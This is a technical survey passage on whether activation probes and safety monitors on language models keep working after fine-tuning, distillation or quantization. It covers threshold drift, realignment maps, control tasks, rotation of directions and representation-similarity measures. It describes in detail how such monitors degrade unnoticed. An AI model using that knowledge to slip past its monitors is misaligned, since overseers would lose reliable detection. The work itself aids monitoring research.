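The false-positive rate can be corrected by running benign prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This requires no new labels, and in the first group it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. It works as intended only if the benign prompts resemble those the detector will process in use.

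*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) separates a displaced threshold from other damage by reporting a frozen probe's accuracy with the original threshold, with one reset on benign prompts, and with the best threshold that could be chosen using the test labels. If accuracy is poor even with the best threshold, the problem is the order of the scores.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found this more serious failure after changing the dataset rather than the model. Resetting the threshold kept false positives near the 5% target, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of unsafe inputs. The best possible threshold raised this to no more than 15%, while probes trained on the new dataset caught 34% to 89%. The problem was visible in the AUC, which was 0.48 to 0.67 for the transferred probes and 0.80 to 0.98 for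 the newly trained ones.

### Probe drift and realignment

Fine-tuning can also make a frozen probe rank examples less accurately. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two chat models and applied them unchanged after various updates. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Across all updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes.

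Refitted probes showed that most of the information was still there. In 42 cases that Duan checked, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

Shire and Kim saw almost no change in AUC, which may be because both their updates and their choice of activations differed from Duan's. They averaged over tokens and used the layer where each probe had worked best before the update, while Duan used the last token at six fixed layers. A stronger initial probe on averaged activations may be less sensitive to small rotations, but neither study tested this directly.

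In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports a more extreme case. As small language models continued training, probes fitted to earlier versions fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still recoverable, though, by mapping the new activations back to the old ones:

h̃ = Ah′ + c

This is an affine map. The matrix A can rotate, stretch and skew the space, and the vector c can shift it. To fit the map, Dingeto ran about 7,000 inputs through both versions of a model and chose A and c to bring each h̃ close to the old activation h. This requires pairs of activations but no labels. The frozen probe then scores h̃ instead of h′.

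The algebra shows why this works. If the frozen probe computes w·h + b, its score on a mapped activation is

w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

The result is another linear probe on the new activations, with direction Aᵀw and a new offset, so realignment can succeed only if the information is still linearly available. In the worked example, subtracting (1.5, 0) and rotating back by 30° restores the frozen probe to 84% accuracy.

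Affine maps restored probe performance in all nine of Dingeto's cases. Three cases apparently compared a model before and after further training, and six compared models trained from different random starting points. In three cases examined more closely, rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and nearly full recovery also required stretching or skewing the space along 16 to 64 directions. Only one of these closely examined cases compared a model with a later version of itself, so half is a rough guide to how much rotation can recover after fine-tuning.

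Duan found that realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, but many probes did much better. For personal information, realigned probes reached an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before fine-tuning. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made performance worse, so the repair depended on pairing representations of the same input.

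A probe's threshold needs to be checked again after realignment, even if its AUC is good. When Shire and Kim realigned activations with regularized linear regression, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With maps that could only rotate or reflect the space, it missed by that much in 13 of 27. Regression may do worse because its predictions vary less than the values they predict, which changes how many scores reach the threshold.

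### When refitting fails too

Dingeto also found cases where the information did become unavailable. One experiment trained a model to bring its activations closer to reconstructions made from text descriptions of them. Refitted probes lost accuracy too, although the model predicted text as well as before. The reconstructions left out details, so training the activations to match them removed those details.

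In another experiment, training with an extra objective had made the presence of 64 chosen words easy to detect from a model's activations. For one group of these words, refitted probes had an AUC of 0.98. The AUC fell to 0.83 after 250 steps of training without that objective, and to 0.79 after 2,000 steps. A model never trained with the objective scored 0.77. No affine map could have restored the old performance, because a realigned linear probe can't beat the best linear probe on the new activations.

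Using a frozen probe without also fitting a new one leaves this question open. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used frozen probes to measure damage to a model's beliefs in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They implanted behaviours such as self-promotion by fine-tuning on synthetic documents that mentioned invented companies and products. One method fine-tuned the chat model directly. The other, called grafting, fine-tuned the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

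The probes were trained on true and false factual statements, using activations from the unmodified chat model, and then applied to statements about whether people, companies and objects exist. On Qwen3-14B, the AUC for separating real from fictional entities was 0.84 before the intervention, 0.75 after grafting and 0.65 after direct fine-tuning. On Llama-3.3-70B, it changed little, from 0.84 before the intervention to 0.83 after grafting and 0.82 after direct fine-tuning.

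The lower scores on Qwen could mean that the model distinguishes real from fictional entities less clearly, or that its truth direction has turned. The model's answers at least partly support the first explanation. Nutter and colleagues measured how likely the model was to describe an entity as real. The gap between real and well-known fictional entities fell from 85 percentage points to 63 after grafting and 39 after direct fine-tuning. For Harry Potter, the likelihood rose from 1% to 55% after direct fine-tuning. Comparing frozen and refitted probes would show how much a turned direction contributed to the fall in AUC.

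### What early studies of BERT concluded

The first studies of fine-tuning tested whether it erases the information about language in a model's representations. Most used BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, and trained new probes for each fine-tuned version. They could therefore show whether the information was still available, but not whether it had moved.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and probed for eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and grammatical relations. Most scores fell by 0.5 to 2 points, compared with a variation of about 0.7 points between repeated fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning on grammatical parsing raised the score for identifying phrase types by 4.4 points. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning causes no "catastrophic forgetting"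 of linguistic information.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) were more cautious about interpreting changes in probe accuracy in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then used probes to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. In the upper layers, accuracy rose by 4.7 points when the probe used the first token, a special marker that BERT uses to represent the whole sentence, but by only 1.5 points when it used the average over all tokens.

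Fine-tuning had probably not taught the model much new grammar. Averaging the original model's activations across tokens already gave about the same probe performance, so fine-tuning may mainly have gathered existing information at the first token. Attention patterns in RoBERTa, a related model, supported this explanation, since the first token spread its attention more widely after fine-tuning.

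Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, by contrast, lowered first-token accuracy on swapped words by 4.6 points in BERT's upper layers and 7.2 in RoBERTa's. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the information was gone or just no longer linearly separable.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) used small neural networks as probes to identify the function of prepositions, such as whether "in" indicates a place or a time. These probes can learn curved boundaries between classes, so a drop in their accuracy is harder to explain by a loss of linear separability alone. Accuracy was 87.8% for the original BERT and 89.6% after fine-tuning on this task. It fell to 83.2% after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which gives all prepositions the same label. Whether fine-tuning preserves information therefore depends partly on whether the new task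 needs the same distinctions.

### What a probe may detect instead

A high probe score doesn't prove that the model represents the property of interest. With enough training data, a flexible probe might recognize individual words in the activations and memorize a label for each one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can do well only by memorizing them.

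They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. Here are some of their results for parts of speech in ELMo, an earlier language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

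All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network is much better at memorizing. This matters especially for refitted probes, because if a powerful probe relearns a property from leftover cues, lost information can appear to have survived. The simplest remedy is a smaller probe. Hewitt and Liang found that penalizing large weights also helped, as did training on fewer examples for parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular method but didn't reliably help.

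*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that memorizes the labels must encode many arbitrary facts, which makes the message longer, so this measure reflects the effort needed to reach the final accuracy as well as the accuracy itself.

Before-and-after studies should run control tasks on both sets of activations, because an intervention may make words easier or harder to identify. Hewitt and Liang found such a difference between two layers of ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), so the first would have looked better on accuracy alone. But the first layer also made words easier to memorize, and its selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, was lower, at 26.0 compared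 with 31.4.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving a word the same label every time it appears, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy on a control task is therefore to memorize each word's label, which makes the task a poor imitation of real language.

A control task should therefore preserve the shortcut that a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched (copied into another run). Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the study also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real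 probes outperformed these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

#### Text-only baselines

Sometimes the words of the input are enough to predict the label. A probe for harmful requests, for example, might detect the word "bomb" rather than harm. To check for this, researchers can train a classifier on the text alone and measure how much more accurate the probe is.

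Merchant and colleagues did something similar by probing BERT's word vectors before any layer added context. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, this baseline scored 89.9, compared with 95.7 for the full model, so most of the score was available without context. A drop of 1.2 points after fine-tuning is about a fifth of the 5.8 points that context added, even though it is small relative to the full score.

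If the inputs are identical before and after an intervention, the text-only score can't change. A refitted probe is unlikely to score below it as long as the activations still identify the words. If the probe scores no higher, its success shows only that the words are still recognizable. Test examples that use similar words but have different labels make this problem less likely.

#### Ceiling effects

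If a probe is already nearly perfect before the intervention, its score can't improve much. A partial loss of separation between classes can also go undetected, because AUC barely changes while the classes remain far apart. Both kinds of change are easier to detect with a harder test set or a direct measure of separation, such as d′.

Zhou and Srikumar measured separation as the widest gap that a flat boundary could leave between the examples of two classes. In the larger of their BERT models, a linear boundary could separate the classes in four of their five tasks before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still pushed the classes farther apart. Fine-tuning on the function of prepositions increased the distance to the nearest other class for all 40 function labels, by an average of 5.3, while fine-tuning on parts of speech decreased it for all 40, by an average of 1.7.

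These distances are in raw units, so they would also increase if every activation became longer. Zhou and Srikumar found that classes moved in different directions and by different amounts, so uniform stretching can't be the whole explanation.

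## Angles between directions before and after

A frozen probe can fail because a property's direction has turned, and the angle between the old and new directions measures how far. Researchers estimate the direction from activations recorded before the intervention, estimate it again by the same method afterwards, and take the cosine between the two. If Δμ is the difference between class means before and Δμ′ the difference after, then

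cos θ = (Δμ · Δμ′) / (‖Δμ‖ ‖Δμ′‖)

A cosine of 0.87, for example, means that the direction has turned by 30°.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the cosine to track how a probe's direction changed during the training of the OLMo models. Between the base model and later versions, the cosine was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, or about 44° and 34°. Among the later versions it was at least 0.998, so nearly all the change in direction happened in the first stage after base training.

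The cosine doesn't depend on length, so it stays at 1 if the two classes move closer together along the same line. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change it either, because that vector cancels when we subtract the class means. The cosine also doesn't measure the spread within each class. If the standard deviation along the direction doubles, d′ halves but the cosine stays the same.

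### Coordinates with very large values

In many language models, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A large value that is the same for every input cancels in Δμ, but one that varies between inputs can dominate the cosine.

Suppose Δμ has 100 ordinary coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and one large coordinate equal to 50. An intervention turns the ordinary part by 90° and leaves the large coordinate alone. The cosine between Δμ before and after is 2,500/(2,500 + 100) = 0.96, an angle of only about 16°. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, say 50 for the large one and 1 for the others, reduces the large coordinate to 1 and the cosine to 1/101, or about 0.01.

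Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, documented this problem for cosines between the activations of different words. In two layers of XLNet, an early language model, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine between random words. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Standardizing each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

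Tsatsos found that unscaled cosines were unstable for directions too. The safety direction runs from the mean activation on safe prompts to the mean activation on unsafe prompts. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine between this direction before and after distillation ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were left out. When Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations, the cosine averaged 0.82, with a margin of 0.007. The two models share a coordinate system only if the same divisors are used for both, although using each model's own standard deviations changed these cosines by at most 0.013.

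### Whitening and the causal inner product

Standardizing is only one choice of coordinates, and other choices give different angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that cosines stay the same when the space is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but not when it is stretched along one axis. Stretching also affects mean differences and probe weights in opposite ways. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, a mean difference of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while probe weights of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The cosine between them drops from 1 to 0.8, though the activations contain the same information. An angle between a probe's weights and a mean difference is therefore hard to interpret, even in a single model.

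Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training doesn't determine a unique coordinate system for a model's representations. A model predicts the next word from the dot products of its final activation λ with an output vector γ for each word. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse transpose of A, can change the angles between the output vectors while leaving all these dot products, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged.

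They therefore propose a causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary dot product with one that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as language and gender. Their version is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe: multiply each vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), then take the ordinary dot product. This step is called whitening. It removes correlations between coordinates and gives every direction equal variance, while standardizing only equalizes the variance of each coordinate.

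In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. It repeats a related analysis and reports similar results for joy and sadness, for categories of random words, and even for output vectors from an untrained model. Perpendicular directions after whitening are therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts independently.

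Park and colleagues studied only the model's final representations. At intermediate layers, researchers can whiten with the covariance of the activations instead, using the same matrix before and after the intervention. But whitening magnifies directions along which activations barely vary, and those directions are often the hardest to estimate.

### Properties with several dimensions

Some properties occupy more than one dimension. For example, models can represent the days of the week as a circle, which lies in a plane. To compare two planes or larger subspaces, researchers use principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in the old subspace and any vector in the new one. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

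Let U be a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the old subspace, and let U′ be the same for the new subspace. The singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the k principal angles between the two subspaces. The mean of the squared cosines is an overlap score, which is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/d for random ones, where d is the dimension of the full representation space. For example, two planes with principal angles of 0° and 60° score (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

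*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) used this score to compare the 16 leading directions of different weight updates. For the small model SmolLM2, fine-tuning on different data gave overlaps of 0.12 to 0.13. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed gave only 0.34 to 0.51, so comparing 0.12 with a perfect score of 1 would exaggerate the effect of the data.

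Principal angles don't measure movement within a subspace. If the circle of weekdays rotates in its plane until Monday is where Tuesday was, every principal angle is 0°, but a probe trained to detect Monday before the rotation no longer works.

### How sampling noise imitates rotation

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above chance. But two estimates of the same direction can be 60° apart, which is a cosine of 0.5, with no intervention, so this value alone doesn't show that the intervention turned the direction.

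Suppose a researcher has 200 examples of each class, and activations vary around their class mean with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. The squared distance between the true class means is 41. Each estimated mean has a variance of 1/200 per coordinate, so their difference, Δμ, has a variance of 2/200 per coordinate. Over all coordinates, this noise adds 4,096 × 2/200 ≈ 41 to the squared length of Δμ, so about half of the squared length is noise.

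Now estimate the direction again from new examples. The two signals match and contribute 41 to the dot product, while the two sets of noise are nearly perpendicular and contribute almost nothing. The expected cosine is about 41/(41 + 41) = 0.5. In general,

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 2/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples per class and ρ is the true distance between the class means, in units of the standard deviation of one coordinate. With ten times as many examples, the expected cosine rises to 0.91, which still looks like a 25° rotation.

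A high AUC doesn't rule out this problem. The true class means in the example are √41 ≈ 6.4 standard deviations apart. Each estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true one, so it still separates the classes by 4.5 standard deviations on new examples, which gives an AUC of 0.999.

Varshney (2026) measured ρ for harmful and harmless prompts in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ρ was 33 to 61, much higher than in the example. With 256 prompts per class, directions estimated from two halves of the data had cosines of 0.98 to 0.99, so noise accounted for only 6° to 12°.

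Estimated directions can be much noisier for subtler properties and with fewer examples. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, estimated sentiment directions from separate sets of about 30 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages. Across four models, the cosine between the two estimates was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Where the cosine was 0.10, a probe at the same layer still classified sentiment with 62.5% accuracy.

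Estimates of a direction can agree closely and still represent the wrong property. At one layer of AfroLlama, a model for African languages, estimates of the sentiment direction for Yoruba agreed at 0.94, but the direction was almost identical to one for sentence length (cosine 0.997).

### Shared prompts and split halves

Using the same prompts before and after an intervention removes much of the noise, because both estimates contain nearly the same sampling error. In Varshney's simulation of quantization to 8 bits, with 89 prompts per class, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original direction. Directions estimated from two halves of the prompts in the 8-bit model had a cosine of only 0.983 with each other. With 4 bits, the cosine with the original fell to 0.965, while the cosine between halves was 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The drop was larger than noise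 would explain, which suggests a real rotation.

But shared noise can also make a rotation look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, suppose an intervention turns the true direction by 90° but leaves each prompt's deviation from its class mean unchanged. The signals now contribute nothing to the dot product, while the shared noise contributes 41, so the cosine is again 0.5. In this example, the same cosine can therefore result from a 90° turn measured with the same prompts or from no turn measured with new prompts.

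Split-half correction addresses both problems. It divides the prompts into two halves and compares the direction from one half before the intervention with the direction from the other half afterwards, so that the noise isn't shared. It then divides by the agreement that noise alone would allow:

corrected cosine = cos(Δμ₁, Δμ′₂) / √(r · r′)

The subscripts mark the halves. Before the intervention, the cosine between the two halves' directions is r, and afterwards it is r′. Researchers average the result over many random splits. In the example, each half has 100 prompts per class, so r and r′ are each about 0.33. If the measured cosine is 0.29, which looks like a turn of 73°, the corrected cosine is 0.29/0.33 ≈ 0.87, which corresponds to a turn of about 30°.

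The correction is unreliable when r and r′ are small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which applies the same correction to comparisons between models, therefore reports corrected and uncorrected values together. It treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

### Rotation after distillation and instruction tuning

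Tsatsos tested whether the size of a rotation predicts how well a probe trained on a base model works on that model's successors. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, namely DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the original developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The prompts came from XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with similar alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

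Each probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. The results below are averages over the eight tests. The last two columns compare the class separation d′ of the old probe with that of a probe trained on the successor.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Change in AUC | Share of d′ predicted by cos θ | Share actually kept |
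|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | 83% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 82% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | 95% | 88% |
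| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | 96% | 99% |

The directions turned by 17° to 35°, while AUC, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUC. Noise doesn't explain the rotations under distillation, because split-half correction changed the cosines between the original and new directions by at most 0.03.

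These results don't prove that the old probes work equally well. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.045 AUC, and the true uncertainty is larger because the eight tests share most of their training data.

To see whether the safety direction turned unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels came from splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three were whether the prompt began with "How", contained a capitalized word after the first, or was longer than the median. Distillation turned these directions by similar amounts. In three of the four model families, the safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 group-based controls, and in the fourth it turned less than all of them. The direction for prompt length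 turned further than the safety direction in every family. A turn of 30° to 35° is therefore ordinary for these distilled models and is little evidence of a change specific to safety.

The cos θ prediction assumes that the classes form round clouds of equal size and that rotation is the only reason the old probe does worse. Under these assumptions, projecting the new class means onto the old direction multiplies the gap between them by cos θ without changing the spread. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more of the separation than predicted. In the instruction-tuned models, they sometimes kept more than predicted and sometimes less. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on only four distilled models.

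The old probes' AUC also stayed close to its original level because the classes were easier to separate in the successors. Probes trained on the successors had AUCs 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base model's probe had on the base model. An old probe could therefore miss a tenth of the separation in a successor and still score about as well as it had on the base model.

Tsatsos repeated the test with prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. But the probes were less accurate to begin with, at 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the text. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts before distillation and 38% to 68% after. Part of the signal that survived the rotation may therefore reflect alarming language rather than harm.

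All the base models belong to the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, and all the distilled models come from one recipe. The study also didn't test whether the safety direction affects how the models respond.

### Why a probe can survive rotation

The angle θ between the directions before and after an intervention can change even when a probe's scores don't, because movement perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w has no effect on its scores. Suppose two class means differ by 4 along the first coordinate, the standard deviation is 1, and the probe uses only that coordinate. If an intervention makes the means also differ by 2.3 along the second coordinate, the direction between them turns by about 30°. The gap in the probe's scores is still 4, so its AUC stays the same.

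A refitted probe's advantage over the old one depends on the spread along the second coordinate. If the standard deviation there is also 1, a refitted probe can reach a separation of 4.6, and the old probe keeps 87% of that, which is cos 30°. If the standard deviation is 4, the second coordinate barely helps tell the classes apart, so the refitted probe reaches only 4.04 and the old one keeps 99%. Rotation into high-variance directions like this one could explain why the old probes kept more separation than cos θ predicted.

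A moderate rotation can also shrink the gap in a probe's scores by more than cos θ predicts. The best probe w for two classes may point well away from the difference between their means. In the two-coordinate example near the start, the angle between them is 56°. If the difference between the means turns another 34° away from w, the two become perpendicular and the gap disappears.

### Probe transfer between separately trained models

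Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested maps for transferring probes between separately trained models, using 30 ordered pairs from four families. They ran 600 neutral, unlabelled sentences through both models in each pair and used Procrustes alignment to find the rotation that best lined up the activations. They then used this rotation to transfer probes based on differences between class means.

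When the label depended only on the prompt, as with harmful requests or the difficulty of maths problems, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the target model's own above-chance AUC. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether statements are true, they kept 86%. They did worse at predicting whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user. AUC there fell from 0.78 to 0.71, partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so a probe trained on one model had learned the wrong labels for another.

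Probes transferred less well with maps that fit the activations more closely than rotation did. Whitened, regression-based and neural-network maps gave average cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 on the neutral sentences, compared with 0.60 for rotation, but the probes' typical AUC was only 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for rotation. Using 20,000 sentences didn't reverse the result.

Alpman and Altun attribute this to directions along which neutral text varies little. A regression map can shrink these directions with almost no increase in its average error, and it shrank the quarter with the least variation about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. This distorted the probe direction for maths difficulty, which had 40% of its squared length in the three quarters with the least variation. Rotation preserves lengths, so it distorted the probes less.

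Even with rotation, the transferred directions often differed greatly from the target model's own. For maths difficulty, the cosine between them was about 0.13, yet the probe kept about 95% of its above-chance AUC. Sampling noise explained only part of the difference. The cosines in the first 12 pairs were still 0.21 to 0.63 across four tasks after split-half correction and an allowance for directions the 600 sentences didn't cover.

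Two probes with very different directions can work equally well if the classes differ in more than one way. Suppose hard and easy problems are 1.1 standard deviations apart on each of two uncorrelated coordinates. A probe that uses only the first coordinate and another that uses only the second both have an AUC of 0.78, although the cosine between their directions is zero.

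## Similarity of whole sets of activations

Probes and directions measure change in a property chosen in advance. An intervention may also change properties nobody thought to check, so researchers use measures that compare all the activations at once. These measures take the activations for the same n inputs before and after the intervention and summarize the comparison as one number. They differ mainly in which changes they ignore.

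### Comparing each input with itself

The simplest measure is the mean per-input cosine:

mean of cos(hᵢ, h′ᵢ)

The cosine ignores changes in length, but the relative displacement length includes them:

mean of ‖δᵢ‖ / ‖hᵢ‖

If an activation keeps its length, its relative displacement is √(2(1 − cos)). A cosine of 0.96 then means that the activation moved by 28% of its length, and a cosine of 0.79 means 65%. Tsatsos's distilled models had average cosines between these two values, so activations moved a good deal even in the models with high cosines.

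Both measures can miss changes when all activations share a large component. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the input. If an intervention replaces every input-dependent part with an unrelated one, the cosine between the activations before and after is still 100/101 ≈ 0.99. Centering, which subtracts each set's mean activation first, brings the average cosine close to zero. It also removes any shift that all inputs share, so researchers need to report that shift separately, for example as a centroid distance. Even after centering, the cosine can stay high when individual features that contribute little to an activation's length change a lot.

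### Comparing the relationships between inputs

Per-input measures need a common coordinate system, which separately trained networks lack. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided this problem by comparing how inputs relate to each other within each network. Their measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be the centered matrix of activations before the intervention, with one row per input, and let Y be the same for the activations afterwards. The dot products between all pairs of rows in X form an n × n table, XXᵀ, of how alike the inputs are. YYᵀ is the corresponding table for Y. Linear CKA, the usual version, is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. An equivalent formula is

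CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables match up to a scale factor.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for matching patterns of scores. It finds one direction in each space such that the inputs' scores along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for another pair of directions whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. With p correlations ρ₁ to ρₚ, one common summary is

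mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

A plain average of the CCA correlations ρᵢ gives a direction with almost no variation the same weight as one that dominates the activations. Projection-weighted CCA instead uses the weighted average Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ, where αᵢ is larger if the scores along the i-th direction account for more of the original activations.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures what is left:

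Procrustes distance = minimum over R of ‖X − YR‖

where R can be any rotation or reflection. Researchers usually divide X and Y by their Frobenius norms first, which puts the distance between 0 and √2, or about 1.41. No search is necessary, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The table shows whether each measure still reports perfect agreement when an intervention does only one thing to the activations.

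| Measure | Adds the same vector to all | Multiplies all by one positive number | Rotates all | Applies another invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per-input cosine (uncentered) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative displacement length | No | No | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance (normalized) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
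| Projection-weighted CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An invertible linear map can stretch and skew the space but doesn't collapse any direction, so a refitted linear probe could still recover the same information. If an intervention only applies such a map, every canonical correlation is 1, and so is any weighted average of them. When the activations differ in other ways, projection-weighted CCA depends on the coordinates because its weights do, so Kornblith and colleagues list it as invariant only to uniform scaling.

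"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that a similarity measure shouldn't ignore how much activations are stretched along particular directions. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions, so the amount of variation along a direction is informative. CCA ignores this stretching, and it also needs many inputs. If a model has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, a linear combination of those coordinates can generally produce any set of values across the inputs, so CCA finds perfect matches even between unrelated activations. With 4,096 coordinates, CCA needs far more than 4,096 inputs.

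### When ignoring rotation hides a change

Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing separately trained networks, but a fine-tuned model shares the original model's coordinates, so a rotation of its activations is a real change.

Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two harmless ones have activations (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A probe that labels a prompt harmful if the first coordinate is positive gets all four right. An intervention then rotates every activation by 90°, which gives (−1, 2) and (1, 2) for the harmful prompts and (−1, −2) and (1, −2) for the harmless ones. The frozen probe now gets two of the four right, no better than chance. But rotation doesn't change any dot product between activations, so CKA is 1. CCA is also 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0. The mean cosine between each prompt's original and rotated activations, however, is 0.

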